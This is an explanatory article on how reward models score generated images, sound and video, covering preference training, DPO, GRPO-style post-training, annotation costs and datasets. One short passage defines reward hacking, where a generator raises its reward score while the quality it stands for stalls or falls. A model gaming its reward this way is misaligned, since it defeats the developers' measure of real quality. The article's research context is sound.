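# Reward models for image, audio and video generation

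## What does a reward model for images, sound or video do?

A reward model scores the outputs of a generative AI system. It takes a prompt and an output, such as "a photo of four stop signs" and a picture, and returns a number that is higher for better outputs. Some reward models instead take two outputs for the same prompt and return the better one. Most reward models are neural networks that learn from people's choices between outputs, but a reward can also be a simple program, such as a detector that counts the objects in a picture. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the generator (the model that makes the image, sound or video) to produce good outputs more often. This training is part of post-training, the stage after a generator has learned to produce plausible material.

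### What a generator learns without a reward

Most current image and video generators, and many sound generators, are diffusion or flow models. They turn random noise into an output over many small steps. To save computation, they usually work on a latent, a compressed representation that a decoder converts into pixels or sound at the end.

Training starts from a real image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁, and blends them:

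xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and is trained to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true velocities. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called rectified flow, as the one behind recent image and video models. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, which is nearly equivalent.

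To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. One large step would produce a blur, because many images are compatible with the same noise and the best prediction under a squared loss is their average. As the image takes shape, fewer images remain compatible with it, so the predictions become sharper. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator often used in this research, takes 40 steps by default.

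The loss does not measure quality, so a dull snapshot in the training data counts as much as a fine photograph. Any viewer notices a sixth finger, but it adds little to the squared error because it covers such a small area. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that an exact model of the images on the web would not necessarily make pleasing images. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey by Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), makes the same criticism about meaning and physical plausibility.

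Some direct evidence suggests that resemblance to data is a poor guide to preference. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely the overall statistics of generated images match those of real ones. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine image models by FID and by human preference and found a correlation of −0.900, meaning that people tended to prefer the models whose statistics were less lifelike. Part of the reason is classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the influence of the prompt. It worsens FID, but people usually like the results. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.09 across six models. Both figures are imprecise because they come from so few models, but neither supports using FID as a substitute for human preference.

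### From one comparison to a score

The usual raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the better one. Suppose a person prefers image A to image B, and the reward model gives them scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores, assumes that each output's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its score:

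P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression in which only the gap between the scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training should make the choice that the person really made as probable as possible, and this is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

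loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as large in the second case. The training signal consists entirely of these corrections, averaged over many thousands of pairs.

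*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. As with Elo ratings, only the differences matter. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. If the two outputs in each pair always share a prompt, the pairs also give no firm basis for comparing scores across prompts.

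A reward model is usually a pretrained network with a small addition. PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues) encodes the prompt and the image as two vectors and takes their dot product. ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) merges text and image features and passes them through a few more layers that output one number. Annotators for ImageReward ranked four to nine images per prompt, and a ranking of nine images without ties yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

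Both learned from pairs, but they are pointwise scorers because in use they take one output and return one number. A reward model can also be trained on pointwise labels, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had the same annotators give both kinds of label to the same videos. The model trained on pairs was more accurate at every training set size. The test was itself about preferences, which presumably favored that model, but the paper also gives a plausible explanation, that two videos can both be rated 4 and still differ visibly.

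A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. If a method needs numerical scores, the judge can compare every pair in a group, and each output is scored by its number of wins. A third kind of scorer writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. These scorers are mostly AI judges, general models that can read images, video or sound as well as text and that score outputs when prompted. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, describe an intermediate method that shows such a model the picture, asks "Is this a good image of" followed by the prompt, and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. This gives a continuous score without written reasoning.

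### Four ways to use the score

**Best-of-N** is the simplest use and leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Any scorer works, including a pairwise judge, because only the order matters. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to choose among images made from varied noise and slightly varied prompts, human raters preferred its choice to the plain output 71.4% of the time. The gain depends on the quality of the scorer. With 50 candidates per prompt from the fast generator FLUX.1-Schnell, Su and colleagues reached 78.1% on GenEval, an automatic test of object counts, colours and positions, against 75.7% with the next best reward model. The drawback is that every request takes N generations.

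**Direct preference optimisation.** DPO trains the generator on preference pairs and skips the separate reward model. The derivation, which Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, begins with the standard goal of reward training:

maximise: average reward − β · KL(generator ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the generator's distribution of outputs has moved from that of a reference, normally a frozen copy of the original generator, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Maximising the reward minus this penalty has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference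 probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss because both outputs share the prompt. This leaves a loss on the generator's own probabilities, which ordinary training can minimise.

Calculating the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image takes a lot of compute, so Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to these models, uses prediction errors instead. The loss falls when the generator, relative to its frozen copy, becomes better at denoising the preferred output and worse at denoising the rejected one. Liu and colleagues extended this method to flow models for video. They found that the direct derivation, which makes β depend on the noise level, led to visual artifacts, and that a constant β worked better.

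DPO needs preference pairs but no scores, though a reward model can create the pairs by labelling outputs. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a variant called Diffusion-KTO needs only single outputs labelled good or bad. *Lens* (2026), a report on an image generator, describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable compared with reinforcement learning. When the pairs come from a fixed collection, however, the generator gets no feedback on faults that appear only in its newer outputs.

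If the reward model is a neural network, developers can use reward gradients to train the generator. They calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score, then work backwards through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Each output then provides a detailed direction for improvement instead of only a single score. DRaFT, a method from Clark and colleagues, raised the scores of an aesthetics predictor more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement-learning method.

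Going back through all the steps takes a lot of memory and can make the gradients explode, so practical versions go back through only some of them. The two early studies disagree on whether the final step alone is enough. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, predicts the finished image from a random point in the last 10 of 40 steps, because training on the final step alone proved very unstable. Clark and colleagues found that training on the final step alone made the most efficient use of computing. They trained only small matrices added to the frozen network, which may explain some of the difference.

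Every part of the path must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in the output produce small, calculable changes in the score. This rules out an object counter and a commercial AI judge that returns only text. For video, the path through the decoder and a large reward model also takes a lot of computation. To avoid this, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward model that reads latents directly.

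**Reinforcement learning with groups of samples.** Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a black box. The generator produces outputs, the scorer returns numbers, and training makes the better outputs more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from language models, does this by comparing outputs for the same prompt with one another. For a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is:

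Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four images score 2, 4, 4 and 10, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last image more likely and the other three less likely. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry scores include for each prompt.

To apply GRPO to flow models, Liu and colleagues had to make the sampler random. A standard flow sampler is deterministic once the initial noise is fixed, but GRPO requires varied samples and the probability of each step. Flow-GRPO therefore adds a little random noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. The update raises the probability of every step that led to an above-average image, but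 it clips large changes and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original generator. All the steps of an image share its advantage, so the update also reinforces any poor steps in a good image.

The rewards in these experiments could be simple rules. For a prompt that specifies a number of objects, the reward was 1 minus the relative counting error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four would earn 0.75. Training on such rules raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Training needed only ten sampling steps instead of the usual 40, which made it over four times faster.

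DiffusionNFT, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DiffusionNFT*, drops the step probabilities altogether. It works as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, and score the finished images.
2. Subtract the group's mean, divide by a scaling factor, clip the result to between −1 and 1, and map it to a weight w between 0 and 1. With a factor of 3, the four images above get weights of 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 1.
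3. Add noise to each image and compute the ordinary velocity loss twice. The first loss, with weight w, uses a blend of the old and new generators' predictions. The second, with weight 1 − w, uses a mirror image of the new prediction, reflected about the old one.
4. Update the generator, let the copy that produces the samples drift towards it, and repeat.

A high-weight image pulls the new generator towards reproducing it. A low-weight image pulls the mirror image towards it, which pushes the generator away. An image of average score has a weight of one half, and at the start of an update its two pulls cancel. The low-scoring images turn out to be essential: when Zheng and colleagues trained on the good ones alone, the generator collapsed. In their comparison DiffusionNFT took GenEval from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed over 5,000 to reach 0.95. (The low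 starting point reflects a decision to do without classifier-free guidance.)

Both methods need only one number per output from the reward and no gradient from it, so the reward can be a rule, a learned scorer or an AI judge. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) lists two examples. Pref-GRPO builds its reward from pairwise preferences, and Edit-R1 feeds an AI judge's output probabilities into DiffusionNFT without training the judge.

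### What the score should measure

Three signals matter most for images, sound and video, and each has its own typical failure. The first is aesthetic quality, or how good an output looks or sounds. Xu and colleagues' list of common faults includes distorted and duplicated limbs, which can spoil a picture that otherwise fits its prompt.

Accuracy includes both faithfulness and factual accuracy. Faithfulness is agreement with the prompt. Su and colleagues post-trained a generator against several reward models in turn and asked each version for "a photo of four stop signs". Only the version trained on their own reward model produced four signs. Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, whether or not the prompt states the relevant facts. For example, a map that puts Portugal east of Spain is wrong under any prompt.

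Synchrony means that sounds match the timing of the visible events that cause them. For example, a video might show a hammer hitting a nail, with the bang a third of a second late. The picture may be excellent and the bang realistic, so a scorer that evaluates them separately will not detect the delay.

Rewarding one quality can work against another. Kirstain and colleagues observed that PickScore often gave a higher score to the more attractive image, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less well.

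Reward hacking occurs when the reward score rises while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that this can happen because the score is only a proxy for human preferences, and optimisation can exploit its flaws.

### Where the method came from

Modern work on reward models starts with video. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of software agents playing Atari games or moving simulated robots. They fitted a reward model to people's choices while the agents were still training on it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the approach into a three-step method for text. They fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on ranked outputs, then optimised the language model against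 the reward model with reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

ImageReward, released in April 2023, was the first general-purpose preference model for text-to-image generation. PickScore came a month later, with labels from people who were making images for their own purposes. It predicted those users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human raters who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing. That is a modest margin over chance, given that a generator is then trained for thousands of steps to raise the score.

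Work on video increased in 2024, at first mostly using methods borrowed from images. By 2025, the video reward model of Liu and colleagues separately scored visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. Researchers began applying GRPO to text-to-speech in spring 2025, and the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) includes a version for cleaning up noisy speech. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), lists OmniNFT, which applies reinforcement learning to generators that make picture and sound together.

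Developers now seldom rely on a single score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) trains video generators on a weighted mix of rewards for text alignment, motion and image preference. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly combines rewards for preference, faithfulness and meeting explicit constraints to train FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4, two leading open image generators.

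## Why are preferences harder to collect for images, sound and video than for text?

Researchers who work on generated media often report a shortage of human judgments for training reward models. *SyncReward* (Guan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of human-labelled data a key bottleneck for models that generate picture and sound together. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) observes that most reward models focus on text and images and offer little support for video or audio.

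Preferences between long songs are slow to collect because people have to play the songs through, whereas they can skim a text and take in an image at a glance. Playing time is a common explanation for sound and video in general, but with short clips most of the effort can go into judging which is better. Choosing carefully between two long texts is also slow.

### How long does a comparison take?

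Comparing two videos or recordings takes at least as long as playing them both. Two 5-second clips take 10 seconds to play, so 100,000 comparisons take at least 278 hours. For pairs of 3-minute songs, the minimum is 10,000 hours. Images have no such minimum because the viewer can see both at once. *GeneVA* (Kang, Silva and colleagues, 2025) paid crowd workers $10 an hour to mark faults in generated videos. At that rate, the playing time alone would cost under $3,000 for the short clips and $100,000 for the songs, with only one person judging each pair.

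Comparing long texts can take just as much time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators choosing between two long answers to a question about a document. A choice took 419 seconds. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take about 11,600 hours, more than the playing time of the songs. The questions were deliberately hard, so this is probably near the slow end for text. Choosing between two short chat replies should be much faster.

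Short videos can also take a long time to judge. In *NarrLV*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students in computer vision to compare videos on how well they told the story in the prompt. The clips ran for 12 seconds or less, but the students needed three to six minutes per video. They had to check each clip against a prompt with up to six successive actions or states, then answer three questions.

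People don't always play a clip to the end. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built CMI-Pref, a set of 4,027 comparisons of generated music, and logged how long the annotators listened. The median clip lasted 30 seconds, and the median listening time was 13.5 seconds. The mean listening time was 22.8 seconds per clip. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,270 hours, an eighth of the 10,000 hours needed to play two full 3-minute songs for each comparison. Listening time was only weakly correlated with clip length (0.28).

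Ma, Xia and colleagues conclude that annotators spend more time on the harder cases. That seems reasonable for judging sound quality, which a few seconds can reveal. But an annotator who stops after 20 seconds cannot know that a song gets much worse in its third minute, so stopping early makes some labels less reliable.

### What makes the judgment difficult?

**Several qualities differ at once.** One video may look sharper while the other moves more naturally and follows the prompt better. An annotator who casts a single vote has to weigh these differences, and the label does not record how. Liu and colleagues therefore collected separate votes on visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt for every pair of videos. In CMI-Pref, annotators judged musicality and agreement with the instructions separately, and preferred the same clip on both in 82% of cases. When the two preferences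 diverged, their average confidence in their judgments about the instructions fell from 3.7 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Separate votes work less well for video with sound. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VA-Judger* that people's preferences for such clips cannot be divided into separate judgments of the picture and the sound. For example, a clean recording of a dog's bark doesn't help if the video shows a cat. Their annotators chose the clip they preferred overall, then ticked the qualities that had decided their choice.

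Text has a milder form of the same problem. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that one answer is rarely better than another in every respect, and their annotators disliked an average of 4.7 passages per answer.

**Flaws are brief or local.** An annotator can mark a bad passage in a text by highlighting words, but a flaw in a video has a position and a duration. Kang and colleagues' annotators watched the whole clip, then chose a category for each flaw, such as shape or physics, and described it in words. They could also draw a box around the flaw in its first and last frames, and the software filled in the frames between. An ordinary vote records none of this. The share of the video inside the boxes correlated only weakly with the clip's quality rating (−0.26), so a low rating is a poor guide to how much of a clip is flawed.

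Timing errors between picture and sound are also easy to miss. Guan and colleagues told their annotators to wear headphones and turn up the volume. The annotators first decided whether the sound belonged to the scene, then rated its timing.

The available figures do not show that people disagree more about music than about text. When several people judged the same CMI-Pref pair of music clips, they agreed 72% of the time on musicality and 69% on how well the clips followed the instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45 for musicality and 0.38 for instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 0.47 for long text answers on a similar scale, Fleiss' kappa. Both studies are small and they use different measures, but they give no reason to think that text annotators agree much more.

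Annotators also disagree about whether an output matches its prompt, not just about taste. The CMI-Pref annotators agreed slightly less about whether the music followed the instructions than about its musicality. Feng and colleagues asked three people which of two videos better showed the scene and objects in the prompt. Although this sounds like a factual question, all three gave the same answer for only 26% of the pairs. On the two questions about the story's events, all three agreed for 38% and 36% of the pairs.

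### Costs beyond the annotators' time

Generating the videos to be compared also takes time. Feng and colleagues report that Wan2.1-14B, an open video generator, needs about 110 minutes per video on an Nvidia H20, a data-centre chip. Two new videos for a single comparison would take one chip about 3 hours and 40 minutes, far longer than annotators need to judge them. For text, by contrast, CH-Wang and colleagues describe the cost of running their language models as negligible next to the cost of annotation.

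Developers can reduce the expense by using each output in several pairs. Liu and colleagues obtained 182,000 comparisons from 108,000 videos in this way.

The labels then go out of date as generators improve. Liu and colleagues built their dataset because the existing ones contained short, low-resolution clips with many visible faults. They warn that a reward model trained on such clips may overlook fine detail and long movements, while penalising glitches that newer generators have mostly stopped producing. HPDv2, a large set of image comparisons from 2023, included no generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, so Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added images from ten later ones in *HPSv3*. They also added good photographs, because a reward model trained only on generated images has no example of anything better.

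Liu and colleagues' labels, which cover generators up to September 2024, may also be going out of date. Huang and colleagues tested the resulting reward model on pairs of clips from newer commercial generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. It matched people's choices 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The age of the labels may explain this, but so may the clips' sound, which the model cannot process. Text labels presumably age too, but replacing the old answers with new ones is cheap.

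Developers can do without preferences for some kinds of text, because they can run generated code against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Images allow a few checks of this kind, such as the object-counting reward in Flow-GRPO, but a generated sunset has no correct version to compare it with. Media developers therefore need preferences for a larger share of their work, though this does not make each preference harder to collect. The contrast is with code and mathematics rather than with text as a whole, since essays and advice have no answer key either.

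### Why do most datasets use pairs?

An annotator could also give each output a rating, which would need only one viewing per output. Huang and colleagues decided against this because experts use rating scales differently. One person may give two paintings a 2 and a 3, while another gives them a 4 and a 5. Both prefer the second painting, but their ratings differ by two points on each. When different people rate different outputs, it is hard to separate these habits from differences in quality.

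Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect by having the same experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. They used 150 paintings in three categories and assigned five experts to each category. The experts rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared paintings in pairs on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

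The result was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. Pairs did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. Part of the advantage may be that pairs allow finer distinctions, since 50 paintings with only five possible ratings must produce many ties. Pairs also worked better in Liu and colleagues' experiment with videos.

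Comparing pairs takes more work, however. Fifty paintings form 1,225 possible pairs, and the experts compared half of them. The study needed 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that pairs kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments, so the larger number of judgments does not explain the result.

Pairwise comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores. To recover a scale from 1 to 5, Zhao and colleagues fixed the scores of paintings whose ratings the experts had closely agreed on, and used the comparisons to order the rest. Their two methods of converting comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points when these scores were fixed and 0.28 points when they were not.

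Ratings make more sense when the scale has a natural top. Guan and colleagues used them for synchrony, with 0 for sound that clearly does not match the action, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a good one. Annotators rated clips individually, so they had to watch each one only once. A perfect match means much the same for a drummer as for a barking dog, which is not true of beauty. The ratings still produce pairs for training, since any clip with a higher rating should outscore any clip with a lower one, even if their prompts differ. Thirty clips, with ten at each level, give 300 such pairs.

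### What do ties and close votes contain?

Some pairs have no clear winner. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so developers often discard these pairs. Liu and colleagues kept them and used an extension of the model with one additional number, θ, which is greater than 1 and sets how readily people call a tie:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ·exp(r(B)))

The formula for the probability that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. If the two scores are equal, each video has a 1/6 chance of winning and the chance of a tie is 2/3. If A scores 3 points higher, the chance that A wins is 80%, the chance of a tie is 19%, and the chance that B wins is 1%.

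The ordinary model often gave very different scores to two videos that people had called equal. The model trained with ties kept most of these gaps close to zero while still separating clear winners from losers. How much this helps depends on the training method. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within a group, so it can magnify even small gaps again when all the outputs are about equally good.

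Ties are inconsistent because people differ in how large a difference they need before they name a winner. For this reason, Ma, Xia and colleagues dropped ties from a set of 2,800 votes from Music Arena, a public site for comparing generated music. They also removed failed generations and votes that both clips were bad, which left 1,340 votes.

Filtering for agreement can also remove pairs on which most people, but not all, have the same preference. Ma, Shui and colleagues used 9 to 19 annotators for each pair they labelled themselves in HPDv3, their extended image dataset. They trained only on pairs for which the annotators' confidence exceeded 95%. If confidence means the share of annotators who agreed, the vote had to be unanimous, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. Suppose 80% of all viewers would prefer image A. Nine randomly chosen annotators would all choose it only about 13% of the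 time, so the filter would usually discard the pair even though the preference is real.

The remaining pairs are mostly easy ones, which make a scorer look better than it is. Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general AI model from Google, agreed with people on 80% of pairs from two generators of clearly different quality, but on only 60% of pairs that a single generator had made from different random noise. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap with their automatic measure of storytelling. It was right on 79–81% of the questions where all three annotators agreed, but on only 63–67% of those where two of the three did.

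Huang and colleagues' hard pairs are the more relevant ones for post-training because each consists of two outputs from one generator for the same prompt, and GRPO and best-of-N compare outputs of this kind. Accuracy on a filtered test set therefore probably overstates how well a reward model can guide a generator.

### How much data is there now?

The table lists some of the main datasets, with the text study for comparison. A dash means the dataset's main description gives no figure.

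| Dataset | What people judged | Size | Annotators | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | Pairs of images | 798,000 pairs | 10 | 59.9% | Ma, Shui and colleagues |
| HPDv3 | Pairs of images | 1.17 million pairs | 9–19 per pair, plus choices by Midjourney users | 76.5% | Ma, Shui and colleagues |
| VideoReward | Pairs of videos, on three qualities | 182,000 pairs | Professionals | – | Liu and colleagues |
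| CMI-Pref | Pairs of music clips, on two qualities | 4,027 pairs | 31 in total | 69–75% | Ma, Xia and colleagues |
| VAPref-10K | Pairs of videos with sound | 10,300 pairs | – | – | Huang and colleagues |
| SyncReward-Data-80K | Single videos with sound, rated 0–2 for synchrony | 80,000 clips | 5 per clip | – | Guan and colleagues |
| Text study | Pairs of long answers | 277 answers | 4 | Kappa 0.47 | CH-Wang and colleagues |

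The agreement figures can't be ranked against each other, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and the percentages do not. Two people who guess between two options still agree half the time. The number of options also matters. In Feng and colleagues' study, any two annotators agreed on only 46–55% of the pairs, but they had at least three options, so guessing would also have produced less agreement than with two.

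The choice of annotators and pairs also affects how often annotators agree. Annotators for HPDv3 first had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which excluded people with very different taste. The dataset also covers a wider range of quality than HPDv2, and wide gaps in quality are easier to judge. Ma, Shui and colleagues present the rise in agreement from 59.9% to 76.5% as evidence of better annotation, which it may be, but screening and easier pairs could produce the same rise.

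These sizes are hard to compare with those of text datasets, because AI models now label much of the text data. CH-Wang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use AI preferences in place of human ones. The training collection from Jin and colleagues gives a rough idea of the balance between text and other media. Of its 317,000 pairs, about 236,000 concern written answers, including answers to questions about images. Another 70,000 concern generated images, 12,000 concern generated videos, and none concern generated sound. Jin and colleagues chose this mix, however, so it doesn't show how much data of each kind exists. Liu and colleagues, for example, had described 182,000 video comparisons nine months earlier.

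Preference data for images is no longer scarce. HPDv3 alone has more than a million comparisons, many with nine or more votes each. There is also a substantial amount for silent video, though developers must keep renewing it because generators improve so quickly. Music has much less. AIME, the largest set of pairs in Ma, Xia and colleagues' survey of human-labelled data, has 15,600. Preference data for video with sound is also still scarce. Guan and colleagues' 80,000 ratings are a large addition but cover only synchrony, and VAPref-10K has just over 10,000 judgments of overall preference.

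Some developers replace some or all human labels with automatic ones. *JavisDiT++* (2026) describes a generator of video with sound whose training used about 25,000 preference pairs, all ranked by existing reward models. *V2A-DPO* (2026) reports about 48,000 pairs for a system that adds sound to silent video. People labelled 2,000 of these because the automatic scorer had trouble judging aesthetic appeal.

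## How are the look of an image and the motion of a video scored?

The simplest learned scorers are aesthetic predictors, which receive an image but no prompt and estimate the average rating people would give its looks. The usual design uses CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, to turn the image into a list of several hundred numbers. A small network called a regression head then converts the list into one score. Developers keep CLIP fixed and train only the head, by reducing the squared difference between its scores and people's average ratings.

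Christoph Schuhmann of LAION, a non-profit that publishes image datasets, released the best-known predictor of this kind in 2022. Such predictors need little data or compute to train. Ma, Shui and colleagues trained their own version on 20,000 rated images with a single GPU, and used it to select the photographs in HPDv3.

The LAION predictor does surprisingly well for a model that never receives the prompt. Ma and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a scorer gives the higher score to the image that people preferred. Random guessing would achieve 50%. On pairs from HPDv2, the LAION predictor reached 76.8%, while CLIP's measure of the match between image and prompt reached 65.1%. People's choices in that dataset evidently depended more on looks than on the prompt, perhaps because both images usually matched it about equally well. On Pick-a-Pic, where people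 judged images made from their own prompts, CLIP did better, with 60.8% against the LAION predictor's 56.8%, probably because people care more about the match when they wrote the prompt themselves.

### Scorers that also receive the prompt

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (another scorer from 2023) take both the prompt and the image as input. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar network. HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues released in 2025, starts from a much larger network, Qwen2-VL-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that reads images and text. The table gives Ma and colleagues' figures for pairwise accuracy, in per cent.

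| Scorer | Starting network | ImageReward pairs | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION predictor, no prompt | CLIP | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

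The older scorers tend to do best on pairs like the ones they were trained on. PickScore leads HPSv2 by almost 7 points on Pick-a-Pic but trails it on HPDv2, which supplied HPSv2's training pairs. HPSv3 was trained on samples from all four collections, so part of its lead comes from having trained on data like the test pairs.

Ma and colleagues also found that HPSv3's performance depended on both its larger network and its newer training images. With the same training pairs, a version based on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 66.3% on HPDv3, 10.6 points below the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger network scored about the same, 66.6%, when trained only on HPDv2.

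HPSv3 processes every image at about 448 by 448 pixels. Many current generators produce images at 1,024 by 1,024, and shrinking them can erase a small flaw, such as a malformed finger in a crowd scene, before scoring.

### A score with a spread

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss treats every label as equally trustworthy. If one person prefers image A and another prefers B, the model can only move the two scores closer together. HPSv3 has a further option, because it produces two numbers for each image: a mean μ and a spread s. The score is a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the predicted probability is an average over all possible draws:

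P(A beats B) = average of σ(r(A) − r(B)), with r(A) ~ N(μ(A), s(A)²) and r(B) ~ N(μ(B), s(B)²)

As before, σ is the logistic function. A standard approximation makes the effect of the spread easier to see:

P(A beats B) ≈ σ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(1 + π(s(A)² + s(B)²)/8) )

With no spread, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A larger spread divides the gap between the means by a larger number and pulls the prediction towards 50%. If A's mean is 2 points above B's, the model predicts that A wins 88% of the time with no spread, and about 73% of the time if both images have a spread of 2.

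If the next label favours B, the loss is 2.13 without the spread and 1.30 with it, and including the spread makes the correction to the means less than half as strong. This label also increases the spreads, while a label favouring A would reduce them. Images with contradictory labels should therefore end up with wide spreads, and a few odd votes should distort their means less.

However, the spread describes one image and its prompt, not a pair of images. People can disagree about whether an image is better than a second one but mostly prefer it to a third, and a single number cannot represent both.

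Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on HPDv3 and 0.1 on HPDv2, but by 2.2 on Pick-a-Pic. This makes sense because Ma and colleagues had already removed most disputed pairs from the data they labelled themselves, whereas each Pick-a-Pic label records one user's choice. The accuracy figures don't show whether the spreads are wider for disputed images.

### Separate scores for video

VideoReward, the scorer from Liu and colleagues, scores each clip separately on visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. It uses Qwen2-VL-2B and reads two frames per second, or about ten frames from a five-second clip. A glitch lasting a tenth of a second will usually fall between frames. Sampling at a fixed rate worked better for judging motion than taking a fixed number of frames from every clip. With a fixed number, the same movement would look faster in a longer clip.

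Many scorers read all their scores from the last position in the input, after both the video and the prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that the same video can then get different scores for visual quality when the prompt changes. They prevented this by changing the order of the input. In a model of this kind, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so they arranged the input as follows:

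1. the frames of the video
2. two markers, one for visual quality and one for motion
3. the prompt
4. a third marker, for agreement with the prompt

A final layer converts the network's output at each marker into a score. The first two markers come before the prompt, so the prompt cannot affect their scores.

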